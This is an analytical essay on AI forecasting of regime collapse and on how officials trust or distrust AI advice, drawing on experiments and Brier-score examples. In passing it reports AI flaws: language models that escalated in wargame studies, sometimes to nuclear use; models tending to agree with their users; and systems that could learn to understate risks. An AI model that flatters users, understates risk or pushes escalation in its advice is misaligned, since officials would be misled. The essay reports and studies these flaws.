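An official should not dismiss a warning system entirely after ten false alarms. Suppose the official starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system works, meaning its alarms are right 7% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, meaning they are right only as often as the base rate of 1.7%. After ten false alarms, the official should lower the chance that the system works to about 36%. The next alarm would then have about a 3.6% chance of being right, which is still enough to justify updating the evacuation plan.

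The evidence on how officials respond to warnings is mostly anecdotal. Bowie, for example, remarked that earlier estimates had "cried wolf" about the Shah, though his remark concerned analysts rather than the officials they served. In February 2026 Caine reportedly told Trump that the Israelis habitually "oversell" their plans. Discounting their claims was probably sensible in that case, but officials will also discount a source known for exaggeration when it is right.

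People can also grow more confident after taking risks that turn out well. The commentator Tucker Carlson went to the White House several times to warn Trump that a war with Iran would destroy his presidency. When Trump told him by phone that it would be all right, Carlson asked how he knew, and Trump reportedly answered, "Because it always is." Iran's weak response to American bombing the previous June had made Trump more confident that a new war would be quick, and his advisers had seen his earlier gambles succeed.

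AI could make the problem worse, because a system that updates its forecasts for every country each day can produce far more alarms than any analyst. Linking each alarm to a particular action could limit them. The system would alert the official responsible for evacuations when a country's risk rose above 1%, but would alert the secretary of state only when the risk approached the level at which a change of policy made sense. Giving the probability with each alarm would also help, since a 7% warning is not wrong just because nothing happens.

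### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast of unrest may make unrest more or less likely, because governments react to forecasts.

Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that such forecasts will tempt some regimes to crack down before anyone protests. They may also draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people. In April 2026 the UN's migration agency forecast how many people in Somalia would be displaced over the next three months, but published less geographical detail than it had. Scognamillo gave no example of a crackdown caused by a forecast, so that danger remains plausible but undocumented.

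A warning could also frighten investors into moving their money abroad. If the currency then fell and prices rose, more people might protest, and the forecast would have helped cause the upheaval it predicted. A ruler might also respond to the warning with reforms, which could calm the public or, as Tocqueville thought, make the danger worse.

Forecasts of calm can also affect events. Brenner cites the intelligence scholar Michael Handel's paradox that a very risky attack can look so improbable that the victim does not prepare for it, which makes the attack less risky. The same could apply to a coup against a ruler whom everyone considers safe.

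These reactions make it hard to tell whether a forecaster is any good. Suppose that ten regimes each have a 40% chance of falling this year. One forecaster correctly publishes 40% for each, and a less perceptive rival says 10%. If the rulers read the first forecast and make concessions that cut the risk to 10%, the expected Brier scores (lower is better) are reversed:

| | Forecaster who said 40% | Forecaster who said 10% |
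|---|---|---|
| Rulers do nothing, and four regimes fall | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Rulers make concessions, and one regime falls | 0.18 | 0.09 |

When a government acts on a warning and prevents an upheaval, the forecaster who saw the danger looks like an alarmist and scores worse than one who missed it. An agency that kept only the better scorer would dismiss the wrong person. An AI system trained on such outcomes could likewise learn to understate the risks that rulers are most likely to act on.

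In principle, a forecaster could allow for the ruler's reaction to the forecast. Suppose the risk of upheaval is 40% if the ruler does nothing, and every 10 points of published risk prompt concessions that cut the real risk by 7.5 points. Publishing 40% would then reduce the risk to 10%, while publishing 23% would reduce it to about 23%. The 23% forecast would be well calibrated, but nobody knows rulers' reactions so exactly. Readers who saw only that figure would also miss the most useful fact, that the risk would be 40% without concessions.

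It is more informative to give two conditional forecasts, such as 40% if the ruler makes no concessions and 10% if he does. But only one condition can come true, so only one forecast can be scored. The National Intelligence Council's report on Iran had the same limitation. Its analysts judged what would happen if the United States attacked. If the report had helped persuade Trump not to attack, nobody could have checked whether they were right.

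## Do officials trust AI advice more than its record deserves?

An official who reads that a friendly government has a 20% chance of falling can err by believing the forecast too readily or by dismissing it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

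Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both cost lives. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents involving American Patriot missiles that killed three people in 2003. Faults in the missiles' automated identification system and the operators' practice of relying on automatic settings both contributed. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

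### Who follows bad advice?

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and decided whether each plane belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether the advice was right.

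People with a little knowledge and experience of AI followed its advice most often. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time if they had no background in AI, 25% if they had a moderate one, and 16% if they had the most. They think people with a little knowledge know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. That is plausible, but the figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on AI rather than excessive reliance. The 16% is less certain because very few people scored near the top of the scale.

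Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for age, skill and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when testing was still under way, but this made almost no difference to the civilians.

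This suggests that people can learn to adjust their trust to the evidence, though military training may not be the reason. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took part in 2025.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. They are probably misreading the 45% figure. They counted 1,592 rounds for the civilians, close to the 1,560 expected if every easy round with AI advice were included. The figure therefore seems to include many rounds in which the person's first answer already agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to change.

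Neither experiment tested the error that matters most for strategic surprise, which is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officials could easily stop asking about countries that a consistently accurate system has rated safe for years.

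### Experts who ignore advice

Specialists may trust AI advice less than its record deserves. Logg et al. (2019) put four questions to 70 American national-security professionals and 301 people recruited online. One question asked them to guess a man's weight from a photograph, and the others asked for probabilities, such as the chance that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. Everyone answered, saw advice that they believed came from either other people or an algorithm, and answered again.

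The online recruits gave more weight to advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave advice little weight whether or not they thought it came from an algorithm. In most such experiments, people move about 30% of the way from their own estimate to the advice, and the professionals moved less than that. If an official gave a regime a 5% chance of falling and then saw an AI forecast of 20%, moving 30% of the way would raise the official's estimate to 9.5%.

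Ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate than the online recruits. However, only three forecasts could be scored, and some of the advice was poor. For example, the algorithm gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did so two days before the deadline. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that specialists resist advice than that following it would usually make them more accurate.

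Much of this resistance may come from people's confidence in themselves. In another experiment by Logg et al., people chose which estimate would decide their bonus. The algorithm's estimate was chosen by 88% of people over another person's, but by only 66% over their own.

Sixteen senior British officials questioned AI findings much harder than they would question ordinary intelligence in an exercise described in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). They had to deal with an imaginary threat to an election, using invented findings from a plausible AI system. All were uncomfortable with systems whose reasoning they could not follow. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why, and would use it to start an investigation but not as the sole basis for drastic action.

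The officials may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching them. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to scrutinize AI advice less as AI becomes part of daily life. Familiarity would be a bad reason to do so, since using a chatbot to draft letters teaches an official nothing about how well it forecasts coups.

Better explanations of AI advice might help. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood 2023), a study for America's National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI explained its recommendations more fully. They also did better when they could choose the amount of explanation, whichever amount they chose. People said they relied more on advice that came with fuller explanations, but their decisions showed otherwise. An agency therefore can't find out whether its analysts overtrust a system just by asking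 them.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model improves people's forecasts. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six numbers, including how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

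People with the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and people with the deliberately bad assistant had one 28% lower. The gap between the two was small enough to be due to chance. It reversed when Schoenegger and colleagues left out a question about Bitcoin, with improvements of 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one.

On its own, the bad assistant overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. Its users were about as accurate on that question as the control group, so they can't simply have copied its answer. They may have gained from thinking the questions through with a capable model. If a government gives its analysts an AI system and their forecasts improve, that doesn't show that the system itself forecasts well.

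People are worse at noticing when a particular answer is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right and made no clear difference where it was wrong. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

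Deferring to AI can still be sensible if the AI is usually right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with AI teammates, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from what both AIs had suggested. The teams got 82% right, while the people alone got little more than a third. But people can check a quiz answer immediately, whereas they may have to wait a year to check a forecast of upheaval.

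A small pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), comes closest to the work of an analyst. People in Berkeley, California, forecast 30 questions on economics, business and international relations from the prediction market Polymarket. Some had help from an AI model, and Ming later grouped them by how they had used it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always answering 50% would score 25.

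| Forecaster | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's answer with little thought | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Worked back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Had no AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI scored about 13.6 on average, hardly better than those without it and much worse than the AI alone. The nine who used it to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. If that result holds up, it is bad news for officials who want AI as a second opinion, especially because models tend to agree with their users.

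This result may not hold up. Two of the groups had only nine people, and Ming assigned people to groups after watching how they worked. Ming also excluded one participant for a Brier score below zero, which is impossible and suggests an error in the data. The best group's average was slightly worse than the market's, though the paper describes that group as matching or beating the market. The contracts were also trading at the time, so anyone who looked up the price could have done about as well by copying it.

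Together, the experiments suggest that people rely on AI too much when they can't check its answer, and too little when they already have a view and consider themselves experts. So a minister reading about an unfamiliar country is more likely to trust a forecast too much, while the agency's senior specialist on that country is more likely to dismiss it.

How the specialist presents the forecast also matters. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* describes research which found that when experts showed lay people a model's projections directly, the future looked so certain that the audience no longer saw a need for experts. Experts who used the projections selectively and kept some of the uncertainty visible still had a role.

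### Why good forecasts may not make good advice

Officials will want to ask an AI system what they should do as well as what will happen. Even Pruet and colleagues, who work for OpenAI, leave open how good AI will become at devising strategy and finding better options.

Officials can score a forecast once its date has passed, but to score advice they also need to know what would have happened if they had done something else. Suppose that in September 1978 an AI system had advised President Carter to press the Shah to share power with the moderates, and that Carter had followed the advice and the Shah had still fallen. The outcome alone would not show whether the advice was useless or was the best available but not enough to save him.

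Accurate forecasts can even lead to the wrong advice. Imagine 200 rulers facing protests, half of them strong and half weak. Concessions reduce the risk of falling for both kinds of ruler, but weak rulers make them more often:

| | Rulers who make concessions | Share who fall | Rulers who make none | Share who fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 3% | 80 | 5% |
| Weak | 80 | 30% | 20 | 40% |
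| All | 100 | 25% | 100 | 12% |

A system trained on these cases without data on each ruler's strength would correctly forecast that rulers who make concessions are twice as likely to fall. An official who opposed concessions for this reason would put the ruler in greater danger. Including that data could prevent the error, but outsiders often find a ruler's strength hard to judge, as they did with the Shah. Tocqueville's remark that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform may partly reflect the same pattern, since governments in trouble have more reason to reform.

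Advice also depends on what the official values. Suppose backing a crackdown would leave an ally with a 10% chance of falling and lead to 1,000 deaths, while urging concessions would leave a 25% chance and lead to 50 deaths. Two officials could accept these figures and still disagree about what to do. If a system recommends either option, its recommendation depends on how much weight it gives the lives relative to the alliance, and the official may not notice this.

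An opponent's reply can also turn a good-looking move into a bad one. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, whose danger is visible only to someone who thinks several moves ahead. A system might be excellent at forecasting what governments usually do and still miss a trap, because the opponent designed the trap to exploit expectations about usual behavior.

Researchers have studied AI advice mainly through invented crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues let language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a benchmark that tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some models recommended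 much more escalation than others, and the models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

The models in both studies are now well out of date. Neither study could show whether the advice was good, because nobody knows how an invented crisis should have ended. But one model may give more aggressive advice than another, and a government would be wise to test for this before buying.

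Brenner also warns that AI is persuasive. He expects a machine built for national-security decisions to have a point of view and defend it. Persuasiveness is a bigger problem with advice than with forecasts, because an official can check a persuasive forecaster's record and find that it is often wrong. Balakrishnan and colleagues say analysts should treat a model's outputs as data points to compare with others, not as finished intelligence. This limit is sensible for forecasts and even more so for advice. An official can ask for the likely results of each option, with probabilities, and then choose between the options.

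### How long does trust take to earn?

A track record can show how far to trust a system's forecasts, but building one for rare events takes a long time. Suppose most analysts give each of 20 unstable governments a 5% chance of falling within a year, while an AI system correctly gives each a 10% chance.

Each government that falls doubles the odds in the system's favour, because the system gave that event twice the probability that the usual view did, and each government that survives multiplies the odds by 90/95, or about 0.95. If two governments fall in the first year, which is the expected number if the system is right, the record favours the system by only about 1.5 to 1. Even if the system is right, there is a 12% chance that none will fall, and the record will then favour the usual view by about 3 to 1.

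If a system correctly gives an event probability p when the usual view is q, each forecast adds an average of p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) to the evidence for the system. With p at 10% and q at 5%, this is about 0.0207. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 145 forecasts on average. At 20 forecasts a year, that is just over seven years.

| System's forecast (correct) | Usual view | Forecasts needed for odds of 20 to 1 | Years, at 20 forecasts a year |
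|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 765 | 38 |
| 10% | 5% | 145 | 7 |
| 20% | 5% | 21 | 1 |

A system's record can show fairly quickly that it is better than the usual view if the two disagree strongly, but this may take decades if the system is only somewhat better. These times are averages, and luck matters a lot. In the case of 10% against 5%, the record still has about a 13% chance of favouring the usual view after 145 forecasts.

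The figures also assume that each government survives or falls independently of the others. Governments that fall in one wave, as in 1989 and 2011, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases, so seven years may be an underestimate.

AI developers replace their models every few months. A model that lasts six months will be replaced before its first one-year forecasts can be checked. Balakrishnan and colleagues want governments to retrain their models continuously. That should keep the models up to date, but much of any track record would then belong to earlier versions.

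An agency could learn something sooner by testing each new model on events more common than revolutions. Within three months, a model could make hundreds of forecasts about protests, resignations and parliamentary votes. Like tournament scores, good results would be evidence of general skill but weaker evidence of skill at forecasting revolutions. Testing a new model on old questions is less useful because its training data may contain the answers.

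The agency could also keep running the old model alongside the new one for a while. If both give similar forecasts for the same countries, the old model's record is a reasonable guide to the new model's skill. If the old one gives a government a 15% chance of falling and the new one gives it 3%, the agency will at least know where it is relying on an untested forecast.

An unproven forecast can still be useful. An official who thinks the system's 10% estimate and the usual 5% estimate are equally likely to be right should act as if the risk were 7.5%. Under the invented figures used earlier, that risk is easily high enough to justify updating an evacuation plan but far too low to justify breaking with an ally.

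### Fitting trust to evidence

All of this requires the agency to store every forecast in advance, with its date, the exact question and the model version. Some governments already collect forecasts routinely. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives the example of Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting programme that uses methods similar to those of IARPA's contest. An agency could enter an AI system's forecasts in a programme like this and score them alongside its analysts' forecasts.

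The agency should then keep separate scores for each topic and lead time, since a good average can hide poor forecasts of upheaval, as it could have for the Canadian analysts. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends showing users, as they work, where an AI has succeeded and failed in each subject, instead of giving them a fixed summary at the start.

Hughes and colleagues prefer a simpler approach for ministers, in which analysts reduce a model's accuracy and consistency to a single confidence rating and provide technical details on request. Busy readers would probably welcome this, and one interviewee in the study warned that detailed information about a tool can lead decision-makers to give it too much weight. But one rating for the whole system could hide the same weakness. A rating for each type of question would be almost as easy to read.

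Printing the base rate and the system's track record beside each forecast would also help. A minister might read "20%; similar countries 7%; 6 of this system's 31 past forecasts near 20% came true". The minister could then see that the danger is unusually high and that the record behind the estimate is thin. None of the experiments above tested this format, but it would be easy to try.

Analysts are also often advised to write down their own forecast before they see the AI's. This keeps the two judgements independent and lets the agency check later whether the analyst added anything. But it does not prevent analysts from relying on the AI too much or too little. The people in the aircraft experiments all answered before seeing the advice, and some still followed the AI when it was wrong. The professionals studied by Logg et al. also answered first, then barely changed their answers. The worst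 forecasters in Ming's study were those who used AI to check a guess they had already made.

A fixed rule for combining the two forecasts might work better. If the analyst's forecast is 5% and the system's is 20%, the agency could report the average, 12.5%. The analyst could override this figure but would have to give a written reason, and the agency would score the overrides separately. Over several hundred forecasts, mostly on common events, it would learn whether the overrides improved accuracy. Some evidence supports combining forecasts this way. Schoenegger and colleagues cite SAGE, an earlier system that merged people's forecasts with those of statistical models and did better than people alone.

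Ming also gave a separate group of 30 people a deliberately less helpful model that asked questions and refused to give answers. In this group, 30% reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with 21% of people using the ordinary models, but they rated it only 1 or 2 out of 10. Analysts would probably stop using a tool they disliked that much.

For the most serious decisions, Hughes and colleagues recommend a short, optional expert briefing on the AI system's limits just before the meeting. They also want a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems used in intelligence, which would be of little use unless it covered each new version.

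These measures deal mostly with forecasts that officials see. To guard against missed warnings, an agency could pick a few countries at random each quarter from those the system classifies as safe, and ask a specialist to argue that the government might fall. The Task Force model would have classified Iran as safe in 1978.
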